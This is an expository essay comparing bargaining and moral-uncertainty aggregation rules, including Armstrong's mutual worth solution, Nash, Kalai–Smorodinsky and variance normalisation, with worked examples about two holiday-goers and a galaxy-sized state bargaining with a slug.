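A planner can choose a common unit and impose the resulting choice, but parties who have to agree can walk away, and some lose much less than others by doing so. Armstrong discussed this difference in power in 2013, in *Gains from trade*. People at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had spent about a year looking for a single way to settle negotiations or merge moral theories. They came to think everyone should maximise a weighted sum of the utility functions, but they found problems with every weighting and had hardly considered power.

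The post gives the example of the New Republic, a state with the resources of a whole galaxy, meeting a slug that may own one leaf. If we scale their utility functions by a method that ignores what they own, such as min-max, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying the slug, and the Republic would refuse. Equal weight isn't obviously fair either, because the Republic's utility function already combines the preferences of countless individuals.

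### The mutual worth solution

Armstrong's answer starts from the view that people in a trade offer each other influence over their own decisions. Each party agrees to give the other's utility function some weight when it chooses. A partner is therefore worth whatever a party would gain by making all of that partner's decisions.

To turn this into a rule, we first fix the default point *d*, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. In simple trades, everyone goes home with the goods they brought. Next we find the outcome *a*ᵢ that party *i* would choose if it controlled everybody's decisions. The party's stake is what it would gain from that control,

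*N*ᵢ = E[*u*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ] − E[*u*ᵢ | *d*].

As before, we divide each party's utilities by its stake, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. If we count only gains over the default, every party scores 0 at the default and 1 with full control. Armstrong called this the mutual worth bargaining solution.

Suppose the slug and the Republic both want leaves, and the Republic could grow a trillion of them. Controlling the slug is worth one leaf to the Republic, while controlling the Republic is worth a trillion leaves to the slug. If we divide each party's utility by the value it places on controlling the other, a leaf counts for 1 if the Republic gets it and for a trillionth if the slug does. The stronger party gets more weight because it has much less to gain from controlling the weaker one.

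The same thing happens on a smaller scale if Uma and Vic will go on holiday C unless they agree on something else. Uma values holidays A to D at 10, 5, 0 and 0, so would gain 10 by choosing for both of them. Vic values them at 0, 6, 8 and 10, so would gain only 2 by choosing.

| | A | B | C (default) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma's gain ÷ 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vic's gain ÷ 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
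| Total | −3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Vic gets his favourite, D. The compromise B, which wins on the min-max scale, now does worse than no agreement, because Vic is nearly satisfied already. If the default were A, Uma would have nothing to gain from control, so her stake would be 0 and they would go on A.

The stake measures what a party wants from the others, which is not quite the same as its power. One commenter imagined a slug that cares almost exclusively about its own leaf and would only slightly prefer a galaxy full of leaves. The slug's stake is tiny by its own standards, so its utilities get a large weight even though it is still powerless. The commenter added that if everyone used this rule, parties would benefit from making themselves care very little about anything they did not expect to affect.

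The rule does limit how much a party can lose. Nobody's normalised gain exceeds 1, and the winning total is at least 0 because the default is always available. So with two parties, neither can lose more than its stake, and the Republic risks at most the equivalent of one leaf. In larger groups, a party can lose more. With three parties, two could gain 1 each while the third lost 2.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules

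Economists already had well-known bargaining rules that use a default point. The Nash solution, from 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains,

(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*)) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*d*)),

among deals that leave nobody below the default. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of its stake,

(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*))/*N*₁ = (*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*d*))/*N*₂,

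and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Uma and Vic need a lottery, which both rules allow, because the only holidays that leave Vic no worse off than C are worth nothing to Uma. Suppose they go on B with probability *p* and on D otherwise. Uma's gain over the default is 5*p* and Vic's is 2 − 4*p*. The product of their gains, 5*p*(2 − 4*p*), is largest at *p* = 0.25. Kalai–Smorodinsky requires each person to gain the same share of their stake, so 5*p*/10 = (2 − 4*p*)/2, which gives *p* = 0.4 and a share of 20%.

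| Rule | Choice | Uma's gain | Vic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutual worth | D | 0 | 2 |
| Nash | 25% B, 75% D | 1.25 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 40% B, 60% D | 2 | 0.4 |

Kalai–Smorodinsky and mutual worth rescale gains by the same stakes, but Kalai–Smorodinsky equalises the rescaled gains, while mutual worth adds them. Some versions of Kalai–Smorodinsky measure the stake only over deals that leave nobody below the default. Uma's stake is then 2.5, and the rule agrees with Nash in this example. The Nash solution needs no stakes, because multiplying Uma's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. Armstrong objected that it therefore includes no concept of relative power, although power can still affect it through the default.

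Nalebuff (2019) asks why people who bargain should gain equally over the default, when they could instead make equal sacrifices from their ideal outcomes. In experiments by Nydegger and Owen, people dividing tokens worth different amounts to each of them came closer to equal sacrifices. One attraction of equal fractions is that we don't have to choose between the two standards, because they agree once we divide by each person's stake. If Uma and Vic each get 20% of their stake, each also gives up 80%.

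*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four assumptions that only the Nash solution satisfies. The deal must lie on the Pareto frontier, the rule must treat the parties symmetrically, and the scale of their utilities must not matter. The fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that ruling out deals nobody would have chosen must not change the result. Kalai–Smorodinsky replaces it with monotonicity, which roughly means that a party must not end up worse off because its best possible outcome improves. Armstrong thought independence mattered only if the process that produced the default also satisfied it, which he considered impossible.

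Another argument for the Nash solution comes from how people negotiate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, cites a model in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejection has a small chance of ending the talks. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

Armstrong objected that multiplying utilities makes no intrinsic sense. Caradonna and Raines's proportional unit partly answers this by turning the product into a sum of logarithms. But *Rational Bargaining* raises a related difficulty: neither Nash nor Kalai–Smorodinsky chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. Such an agent never strictly prefers randomising between two options to taking the better one. Yet in the holiday example the Nash product is 0 for D and 1.25 for the lottery between B and D, even though B alone is unacceptable. Mutual worth avoids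 this because a lottery's total is the average of its outcomes' totals.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, classifies bargaining rules by how they interpret utilities. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, utilities only represent preferences over gambles. Under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, they measure willingness to pay and can be compared directly. Mutual worth has features of both groups because it adds utilities, as the utilitarian rule does, but first removes their original units.

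The rules diverge further when some parties share a goal. Treutlein considers three people dividing a surplus of one unit, where two of them have the same utility function and so both benefit from whatever goes to their shared goal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives that goal half the surplus, as if the two people were one, and Nash gives it two thirds. Under mutual worth, all three stakes are 1. Each unit spent on the shared goal then adds 2 to the total, while a unit spent on the third person adds 1, so the shared goal gets everything.

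### Losing everything to a slightly richer partner

Wei Dai tested mutual worth on two people who can only divide what they already own. Alice and Bob each have one unit of a resource and keep it by default. Alice's utility equals the amount she has. Bob's utility equals the amount he has up to one unit, then rises by 1/9 per unit until he has 1.9 units, where it reaches its maximum of 1.1.

Control would raise Alice's utility from 1 to 2 and Bob's from 1 to 1.1, so their stakes are 1 and 0.1. Dividing each party's utilities by their stake leaves Alice's unchanged and multiplies Bob's by ten. Each unit Bob gains between 1 and 1.9 then adds 10/9 to his scaled utility, while each unit Alice loses subtracts 1 from hers. Bob therefore ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, although the transfer raises Bob's original utility by only 0.1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would leave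 them with one unit each, because any transfer would make one of them worse off.

Armstrong confirmed the result and attributed it to Bob's low maximum. Diminishing returns mattered only because they produced that maximum. He added that a jump in utility at the right place can have the same effect. If Alice's utility jumped to 2 when she had 1.05 units and stayed at 2 beyond that, she would get 1.05 units and Bob would get 0.95.

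In Dai's other case, both people value every unit equally, and one starts out slightly richer. Suppose Alice has 10 units and Carol has 9. Alice would gain 9 units from controlling everything and Carol would gain 10, so a unit counts for 1/9 if Alice gets it and 1/10 if Carol does. Alice therefore gets all 19 units. If Carol had started with 11, she would have gotten everything instead.

Another commenter noticed that this can make a gift harmful. Before they bargain, someone offers Alice one unit on condition that Carol gets three.

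| Alice's answer | Alice has | Carol has | Alice's stake | Carol's stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | Alice takes 19 |
| accepts | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 | Carol takes 23 |

Alice should refuse the gift, even though it would make both of them richer. The commenter suggested setting the default before the offer arrives, because accepting it is a decision Carol would value controlling. Alice and Carol then hold 10 and 9 units by default, and 23 are available, so their stakes are 13 and 14. Alice accepts the gift and takes everything, so Carol still loses all she has. The earlier default does restore Alice's incentive to accept, provided the parties can agree on a moment before any such offers arose.

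Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum will almost always pick one end of a straight line of possible deals. He expected long straight lines to be rare, because people value most goods unequally and with diminishing returns. He also denied that the richer party always wins. Suppose Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100, and getting all the money would raise either one's score by 1. If losing everything lowers Alice's score by 1 but Bob's by only 0.5, giving all the money to Alice raises the total by 0.5, while giving it all to Bob leaves the total unchanged. Alice wins only because Bob values each dollar he might gain about twice as much as each dollar he already has, which is the reverse of how people usually value money.

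The rule looks better when cooperation creates something new. A critic of the post described two people who can recover a treasure together. Suppose Bob could get a third of its value alone and Alice could get nothing. Alice could then gain up to the whole treasure by cooperating, and Bob up to two thirds of it, so the rule counts each percentage point of the treasure's value 1.5 times as much for Bob as for Alice.

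| | Cup | Sword | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the value to Alice | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the value to Bob | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Bob's share × 1.5 | 45% | 60% | 45% |

Alice gets the cup and Bob gets the sword and the map, and both are much better off than they would be alone. But if they valued the items identically, Bob would get all three. The critic concluded that the rule strongly favours the powerful. Armstrong answered that if Bob could recover most of the treasure alone, Alice would be contributing little, and she would still get anything she wanted badly enough.

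### Accepting losses for the sake of gains

Armstrong knew that mutual worth could leave a party worse off than no deal, and defended this. Suppose that under the best available deal, one party gains ½ of its stake and the other loses ¼. A party equally likely to be on either side of such deals gains an average of ⅛ from each, but would gain nothing by refusing them all. The same reasoning favours mutual worth over Kalai–Smorodinsky. If Kalai–Smorodinsky would give both parties *h*, the best total *x* + *y* is at least 2*h*, so a party equally likely to receive *x* or *y* averages at least *h*.

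He also expected losses to be rare. If any available deal has a normalised total above 1, neither party can lose, because neither party's gain can exceed 1. Such deals occupy a quarter of the triangle in which the winning deal must lie. If ten deals fell at random in that triangle, the chance that all ten missed this quarter would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A commenter doubted that deals are spread so evenly, because deals with large joint gains are harder to find than deals with small ones, and a negotiation tends to offer either many of them or none.

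Dai's counterexample to the averaging argument uses three people who all value every unit equally. Suppose Alice has 10 units and is equally likely to meet Carol, who has 11, or Dave, who has 0.1. She loses 10 units to Carol or gains 0.1 from Dave, an average loss of 4.95. With Carol, her stake is 11 units, so she loses 10/11 of it. With Dave, her stake is 0.1 units, and she gains all of it. The prospect therefore looks slightly favourable in normalised terms, with an average gain of about 0.05.

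The normalised average is misleading because a whole stake is worth 11 units in one meeting and 0.1 in the other. Another commenter made this objection in general terms, arguing that the *x* and *y* in Armstrong's argument are in different units, so Alice can't tell from their sum what to expect.

Armstrong replied that he had assumed maximum ignorance about whom one might meet and what they might want. Someone with complicated values could then face a deal and its mirror image with both stronger and weaker partners, so the differences in scale might cancel out. He also thought the counterexample would fail if Dave had only slightly less than Alice. A smaller gap reduces the expected loss but doesn't remove it, because Alice could still lose 10 units and would gain fewer than 10. Armstrong accepted that settling the question required proper probabilities over partners' utilities. Treutlein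 doubts that ignorance helps, since parties always have some beliefs about whether a compromise will benefit them and will refuse it if they expect to lose.

Armstrong offered the alternative of considering only deals that improve on the default for everyone. Under this restriction, everyone in Dai's cases keeps what they have. Armstrong argued that it would do worse on average, because a party that can never lose ¼ also gives up the chance to gain ½ at someone else's expense.

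A closely related rule has a more rigorous defence. The rule in Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007) also divides each party's gain over the status quo by that party's maximum gain and adds the results, but it counts only deals that everyone would accept, both in measuring the maximum and in choosing. Pivato models a society that chooses one rule for an endless series of random bargaining problems, in which each member is equally likely to occupy each role. For a certain class of such problems, Pivato proves that this rule gives everyone the highest expected utility of any rule that doesn't depend on the units of the utility functions. The proof supports adding rescaled gains, but it can't show that people should also accept losses, because every rule Pivato compares requires unanimous consent.

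Pivato also assumes that the set of possible deals has a curved edge. Uma and Vic's set has a straight edge, so the rule gives every deal along it the same score. Uma's maximum gain is 2.5 and Vic's is 2, so a lottery with probability *p* of B scores 5*p*/2.5 + (2 − 4*p*)/2 = 1 for every *p* from 0 to 0.5.

### Where the default comes from

All these rules take the default as given. Armstrong uses it to distinguish offers, whose outcomes are better than the default, from threats, whose outcomes are worse. But a threat can also change the default. Treutlein describes a game that shows this, played here by Uma and Vic. Uma can give way to Vic, which lowers her utility by 1 and raises his by 3. Vic can obstruct Uma, which lowers her utility by 3 and his by 1. The first number in each cell is Uma's utility and the second is Vic's.

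| | Vic leaves Uma alone | Vic obstructs Uma |
|---|---|---|
| Uma holds firm | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Uma gives way | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

If both pursue their own interests, Uma holds firm and Vic leaves her alone. With that default, Uma already has her best outcome, and none of the three bargaining rules makes her give way. Treutlein uses the game as an objection to variance normalisation. Both utility functions have a variance of 2.5, so adding them makes Uma give way, and she ends up worse off than without a compromise.

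If Vic commits to obstructing Uma unless they reach a deal, the default becomes −3 for Uma and −1 for Vic, and the stakes become 3 and 4. The mutual worth total is then 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67 if Uma gives way and Vic leaves her alone, compared with 3/3 + 1/4 = 1.25 if she holds firm. The Nash product is also higher if she gives way (8 compared with 3), and under Kalai–Smorodinsky she gives way with a probability of 69%. The threat therefore benefits Vic under all three rules, even though he never carries it out.

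*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes an approach in which each party chooses a fallback strategy and the two strategies together determine the default. Diffractor looks for versions that reward threats less, but regards the problem as open. Vartiainen's *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (2007) studies problems with no given default. The rule that satisfies extended versions of Nash's assumptions chooses a deal and a reference point together to maximise the Nash product over both.

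Armstrong published two follow-ups in July 2013. The first, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013), showed that an independently fixed default does not protect honest parties from a liar who knows everyone's preferences. Under all three rules, the liar can obtain any outcome that the rule counts as better than the default, by understating the value of the other such outcomes. If both parties lie this way, they usually end up at the default.

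The second, *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)*, appeared on 31 July. One way to replace the default is the anti-agent that *Gains from trade* suggests. It has the same aims as the nemesis of the min-max scale, but it controls only the other party's decisions.

In the game above, an anti-agent in Vic's place would obstruct Uma, who would hold firm and get −3. With full control she would get 0, so her stake is 3. An anti-agent in Uma's place would hold firm, leaving Vic with 0. With full control he would get 3, so his stake is also 3. If Uma gives way instead of holding firm while Vic leaves her alone, she loses a third of her stake and Vic gains all of his, so the group has her give way. Vic's power to obstruct Uma affects the scale even though he has made no threat.

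## Checking whether equal stakes give equal influence

Dividing by a stake makes that stake equal for everyone, but it doesn't necessarily give everyone equal influence over the decision. Min-max and mean-max each make a stake equal for Uma and Vic, but they go on holiday B under min-max and on D, Vic's favourite, under mean-max. MacAskill and colleagues judge scales by a principle of equal say, which holds that two theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over what the decision-maker does.

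The reason is that a method for handling moral uncertainty should be neutral between theories. If a decision-maker is nearly sure of a theory, the method should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining probability to the view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we assume that the two views agree about the value of a life, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person must not lie even to save everyone on Earth. Philosophers call such dominance by an improbable theory fanaticism. As an alternative to rescaling, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing the option with the highest median valuation, or the highest average once the most extreme valuations are left out.

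It's clear what equal influence requires when two utility functions have the same values in a different order. Suppose Vic valued the holidays at 0, 0, 5 and 10, the same four numbers as Uma's. We could then treat them as sharing one utility function and differing only about which holiday is which. Armstrong's *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017) applies this idea to an agent unsure of its own values. The agent's uncertainty becomes ordinary uncertainty about the consequences of its options, so it should weight each function by its credence in that function and add them. If all options are equally likely in the random draw, every method that sets a function's scale from that function alone gives this answer, because the two functions have the same extremes, average and spread. Such methods can disagree only when the functions' values are distributed differently.

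### Four ways to distribute the values

MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare theories with different distributions. To illustrate their cases with numbers, suppose each theory rates ten options between 0 and 1. A top-heavy theory rates nine options at 1 and one at 0, while a bottom-heavy theory rates one at 1 and nine at 0. A bipolar theory rates five at 1 and five at 0. An example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and no wrong is much worse than another. An outlier theory rates one option at 1, one at 0 and eight at ½. An example is a utilitarian view whose best and worst possible worlds are far from anything that usually happens. The table shows the gap between each theory's best and worst options after normalising.

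| Scale | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min-max | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mean-max | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| min-mean | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| mean-difference | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| variance | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.5 |

Mean-max gives the top-heavy theory nine times the weight of its mirror image, and min-mean does the opposite. Min-max gives the mirror images equal influence, but not the bipolar and outlier theories. When those two have equal ranges, two randomly drawn options differ by 0.5 on average according to the bipolar theory and by only 0.18 according to the outlier theory, so the bipolar theory prevails in most disagreements. Variance and mean-difference both reduce the bipolar theory's range relative to the outlier theory's. MacAskill and colleagues don't think intuition can decide between variance and mean-difference, and they accept that other cases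 might count against both.

Sophie must choose whether to lie to a murderer to save her family of four. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, which is a bipolar theory, and 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism, which is an outlier theory. Because the theories differ in this way, the ban outweighs the utilitarianism under min-max.

Whether variance does better depends on how rare the utilitarian extremes are. Suppose again that half of Sophie's options involve an absolute wrong. If the utilitarian theory's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) is ten lives, lying gains about 0.4 and loses 0.02, as it did on the mean-difference scale, so she should lie.

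But variance squares every distance from the average, so rare extremes count heavily. If one option in a billion is ten billion lives better or worse than average, those options raise the standard deviation to about 316,000 lives. The gain from lying falls to about 0.00001, so Sophie must tell the truth after all. The same extremes add only about 20 lives to the mean difference. If ordinary options differ by ten lives on average, lying gains about 0.13 on that scale, so she should still lie. Under variance, she should lie only if the extremes are rarer than about one option in 2.5 quadrillion. The case counts strongly against min-max, but it supports the mean difference better than variance.

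Measuring the spread over fewer options can reduce the effect of extremes. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested using the random dictator lottery, which would exclude atrocities that no theory favours. With that lottery, Uma's and Vic's standard deviations are both 5, and the choice is B.

### Distance from indifference

MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for normalising by variance that don't depend on examples, and each makes "equal say" precise in a different way. One starts from a theory that rates all options equally and so can't affect any decision. The further a theory's utilities are from this uniform pattern, the more influence the theory has. We can imagine starting every theory at the uniform pattern and letting each move the same distance away from it.

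To measure the distance, we treat each option as a dimension. Uma's utilities for the four holidays are the coordinates of a point, (10, 5, 0, 0), and the nearest uniform point is (3.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75), her average repeated four times. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between them is

√(6.25² + 1.25² + 3.75² + 3.75²) ≈ 8.29.

Vic's point is (0, 6, 8, 10), which is about 7.48 from its nearest uniform point. These distances are twice the standard deviations, which are 4.15 and 3.74. With *n* options, the distance is always √*n* times the standard deviation. The article mistakenly says the two are equal, but this doesn't affect the result because √*n* is the same for every theory. Giving everyone the same distance is therefore equivalent to variance normalisation.

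| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma's utility ÷ 4.15 | 2.41 | 1.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Vic's utility ÷ 3.74 | 0 | 1.60 | 2.14 | 2.67 |
| Total | 2.41 | 2.81 | 2.14 | 2.67 |

The compromise, B, wins, as it does on the min-max and mean-difference scales.

We could also measure distance in other ways. If we add up the absolute gaps between the coordinates, the nearest uniform point is at the median, and the resulting scale equalises the average deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, the nearest uniform point is halfway between the best and worst options, and the resulting scale is min-max.

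| Measure of distance | Uma's distance | Vic's distance | Scale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the gaps | 15 | 12 | deviation from the median | B and D tie |
| Pythagoras | 8.29 | 7.48 | variance | B |
| largest gap | 5 | 5 | min-max | B |

These three belong to an infinite family of measures, none of which yields mean-max or min-mean, because a theory and its inversion are always equally far from uniformity. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Pythagorean measure because it is the only one in the family that treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right one. Peitler and Schlag support min-max with their own proof and list other derivations of it by Dhillon and Mertens, Börgers and Choo, and Marchant, among others. The distance argument rules out some scales, but using it to choose among the rest requires a reason to think that influence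 works like ordinary distance.

### The gain from a little more credence

The other argument is more directly about influence. In voting theory, a person's voting power is the probability that their vote decides the election, assuming every combination of the other votes is equally likely. MacAskill and colleagues apply this idea to theories. They slightly increase the credence in one theory, reduce the credence in every other theory by the same proportion, and ask how likely this is to change the decision.

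Suppose the other theories together prefer B to A by an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. We add 1% credence in a theory that prefers A to B by 5. This changes the choice only if the others prefer B by less than 5 × 1/99, or about 0.05, which has a probability of about 0.25%. If the added theory prefers A by 10, the probability doubles to about 0.5%. For a small credence *p* and a gap Δ between the options, the probability is roughly

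*p* × *f* × Δ,

where *f* measures how likely the other theories are to be almost evenly balanced. Averaging over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the mean difference. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the mean-difference scale is therefore the right one.

But some changes matter more than others. According to utilitarianism, it is far more important to prevail when a million lives are at stake than when the question is whether to prick someone with a pin. We should therefore multiply the chance of changing the decision by the gain from doing so, which is the same gap Δ. The expected gain is

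*p* × *f* × Δ².

In the example, doubling the gap from 5 to 10 roughly quadruples the expected gain, from about 0.013 to about 0.05. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equalising the expected gain gives variance normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues require the gain to be measured in the unit used for making the decision. They prove that variance normalisation is the only method that meets this condition and gives every theory the same expected gain.

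The proof requires five assumptions about the decisions that might arise and the combined valuation of the other theories.

- The probabilities of different combined valuations vary smoothly. If there were a real chance that the others were exactly balanced, even the tiniest credence would settle the matter.
- The chance of changing the decision, divided by the added credence, stays below a limit whose average over all decisions is finite.
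- Relabelling the options makes no difference to the probabilities of the others' valuations.
- No range of valuations by the others has zero probability.
- Whether one option is available is independent of which other options are.

The last three assumptions describe someone who knows almost nothing about the other theories or the coming decision, but Uma and Vic know each other's preferences. A tiny increase in either person's weight would change nothing, because B leads D by 0.14. Vic would get D if his share of the total weight rose from 50% to just over 53%, but Uma would need just over 57% to get A. The theorem establishes equal influence on average over decisions that nobody has seen yet, not in any particular decision.

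In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) find this argument more compelling than the distance argument. It also gives a reason for the squares, which the distance argument assumes.

### The price of extra influence

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong listed variance among the scales that don't seem to fit his framework, because it depends on the square of the utility. He had written in 2018 that he didn't fully understand what variance normalisation meant, though he knew Cotton-Barratt had shown that it resists lying in some circumstances. The second theorem suggests a way to fit variance into the framework. Neither Armstrong nor MacAskill and colleagues make this connection, so what follows is an unpublished inference from their work.

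Suppose Uma can buy a little extra weight before she knows what the decision will be or what anyone else wants. The larger the gap between her utilities for two options, the more likely the extra weight is to change the choice between them, and the more she gains when it does. What she would pay therefore grows with the square of the gap. For two holidays picked at random, the average squared gap is 34.4 for Uma and 28 for Vic.

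We can't simply divide by this price. If we multiplied Uma's utilities by three, both the chance of changing a choice and the gain from it would triple, so the price would rise ninefold and dividing by it would overcorrect. But Uma's weight acts through her normalised utilities, while she pays in her original ones. If we divide her utilities by *s* before adding them to everyone else's, the chance of changing a choice is proportional to Δ/*s* and the gain is still Δ. Her price is then

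*N* = *c* × *σ*²/*s*,

where *σ* is her standard deviation and *c* is the same for everyone. Armstrong's method requires us to divide by the price itself, so *s* must equal *N*. This gives *s*² = *c* × *σ*², so *s* is proportional to the standard deviation. Variance normalisation is the only scale that agrees with its own price for extra influence.

Suppose a lottery chooses the holiday and Uma buys a little extra weight in it. Under the theorem's assumptions, each holiday's chance then rises or falls in proportion to how far its utility to her is above or below her average. For example, its chance might rise by a tenth for each standard deviation above her average and fall by a tenth for each one below.

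| | A | B | C | D | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even draw | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |
| adjusted for Uma | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0.415 |
| adjusted for Vic | 21.0% | 25.0% | 26.3% | 27.7% | 0.374 |

Uma would pay 0.415 for her adjustment and Vic would pay 0.374 for his, each exactly a tenth of that person's standard deviation. Variance therefore fits Armstrong's form. The mean-max scale is based on what someone would pay for full control over a random draw, while variance is based on what they would pay for a small amount of influence over it.

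*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) reaches variance normalisation by a related route. It gives each moral theory an equal budget for buying votes on an AI agent's actions. When each theory spends its budget strategically, a compromise that is no theory's favourite can't win, and a theory with little at stake can spend as much as one with a great deal. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a form of variance normalisation results if the budget instead limits the scale of each theory's utilities. For example, if casting *v* votes costs *v*² and the votes must be proportional to the utilities' distances from their average, the total cost is proportional to the sum of the squared distances, so equal budgets mean equal variances.

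The price grows with the square of the gap only when the extra weight is extremely small. Suppose the others' preference is again anywhere between −10 and 10, and we add 1% credence in a theory that prefers A to B by 100,000. The theory changes the choice to A whenever the others prefer B, which is half the time, so the expected gain is 50,000. The formula gives about five million, because it implies that the probability of changing the choice is far above 1. Variance therefore exaggerates what a realistic amount of influence is worth to a theory with rare extremes, and scales that theory down too far. This is why a few extreme options were enough to make Sophie tell the truth.

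### Theories with higher stakes

A theory has no claim to fair treatment, and MacAskill and colleagues disagree with each other about whether equal influence matters to how theories really compare. *Moral Uncertainty* avoids the question by using variance only for theories that have no common unit. Its example of such theories is utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for worse-off people. Suppose a drug would give Betty nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If Betty is 16, she gains √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view and 9 on the utilitarian view. If she is 64, she gains about 0.54 on the prioritarian view and still 9 on the utilitarian view. If saving her life is equally valuable on both views, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second, so equating the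 value of saving a life doesn't give the theories a common scale.

Other theories do seem to share a unit, and giving them equal influence then distorts the comparison between them. The book describes two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals at half the value of a human.

| | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
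| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

The natural reading is that humans have the same value on both views and that more is at stake on the second. With equal credence in each, one human is then worth four animals. But the standard deviations are 47 and 216, so after variance normalisation a human counts for less than a quarter as much on the second view as on the first. The view that counts animals loses influence because the world contains more value on that view, and one human is now worth about eleven animals.

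A person's changes of mind raise the same problem. The book's example is Meursault, who gradually concludes that art has no value, then that other people's welfare has none, and finally that his own happiness has none. With each change he thinks less is at stake, but a scale that equalises the spread magnifies whatever he still values. When he no longer values anything, the stakes on that scale drop suddenly to zero.

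Two theories can even differ in their stakes while ranking every gamble identically. Suppose someone who cares more about family than about strangers decides that everyone matters equally. They might conclude that family matters only as much as they previously thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as they previously thought family did. Both views recommend the same acts, but more is at stake on the second. No scale computed from a theory's own preferences can represent this difference, including scales based on payment in the theory's own utility. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), which studies how AI agents can combine moral theories, also allows for unequal stakes. For example, an absolute ban on torture may treat torture as an order of magnitude worse than consequentialism does.

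In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) tries to combine equal say with sensitivity to stakes. Each theory gets the same fixed number of points, divided among the options. With 100 points and four options, the split might be 98, 1, 1 and 0 for a theory on which a great deal is at stake, and 26, 25, 25 and 24 for one on which little is. But the result depends on where each theory's zero is, which preferences over gambles don't determine. With Uma's and Vic's utilities as given, the rule matches Sen's and chooses A. If we first add 10 to all of Uma's utilities, their sum rises from 15 to 55 and the choice becomes D, although her preferences are the same.

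Variance doesn't depend on where a utility function's zero is set, but it changes when someone lists an option twice, unless the option's probability is split between the copies. Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* (2017) accepts that the clone test matters less once the options have probabilities. With probabilities, variance can also normalise many theories that have no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism, for which min-max is undefined. This works as long as extreme options are improbable enough to keep the variance finite.

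For theories that share a unit, *Moral Uncertainty* suggests keeping them on their common scale and normalising them as a group against the others. In the animal example, the standard deviation of all six values in the table is 170, and dividing both views by 170 keeps a human worth four animals. However, the book assumes that we can compare only differences in value between theories, not levels. Adding 1,000 to every value on one view would leave every difference unchanged but greatly increase the group's variance. Averaging the two views' separate variances avoids this problem and gives a common divisor of about 156. The decision-maker still has to judge which theories share a unit, because this can't be determined from the theories' utility functions.

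## Preventing false reports

Every scale so far assumes that the parties report their utilities honestly. In a footnote to *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong concedes that asking for a stake gives people a reason to lie, but adds that bargaining can't avoid this problem. If Uma could simply announce her stake, she would understate it to gain weight. Computing the stake from her whole reported utility function prevents this, but she can still misreport how her options compare.

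### Lying about the compromise

Uma values holidays A to D at 10, 5, 0 and 0, and Vic values them at 0, 6, 8 and 10. Suppose the group uses the min-max scale and gives Uma a weight of 0.49 and Vic a weight of 0.51. The table shows the totals when Vic reports honestly and when he reports B as 2 instead of 6.

| Vic's report for B | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 0.490 | 0.551 | 0.408 | 0.510 | B |
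| 2 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.408 | 0.510 | D |

By lying, Vic gets his favourite, D, and Uma loses everything she would have gained from the compromise. The lie has no downside for Vic, because his best and worst holidays are still 10 apart. Any report below about 5.2 would have worked.

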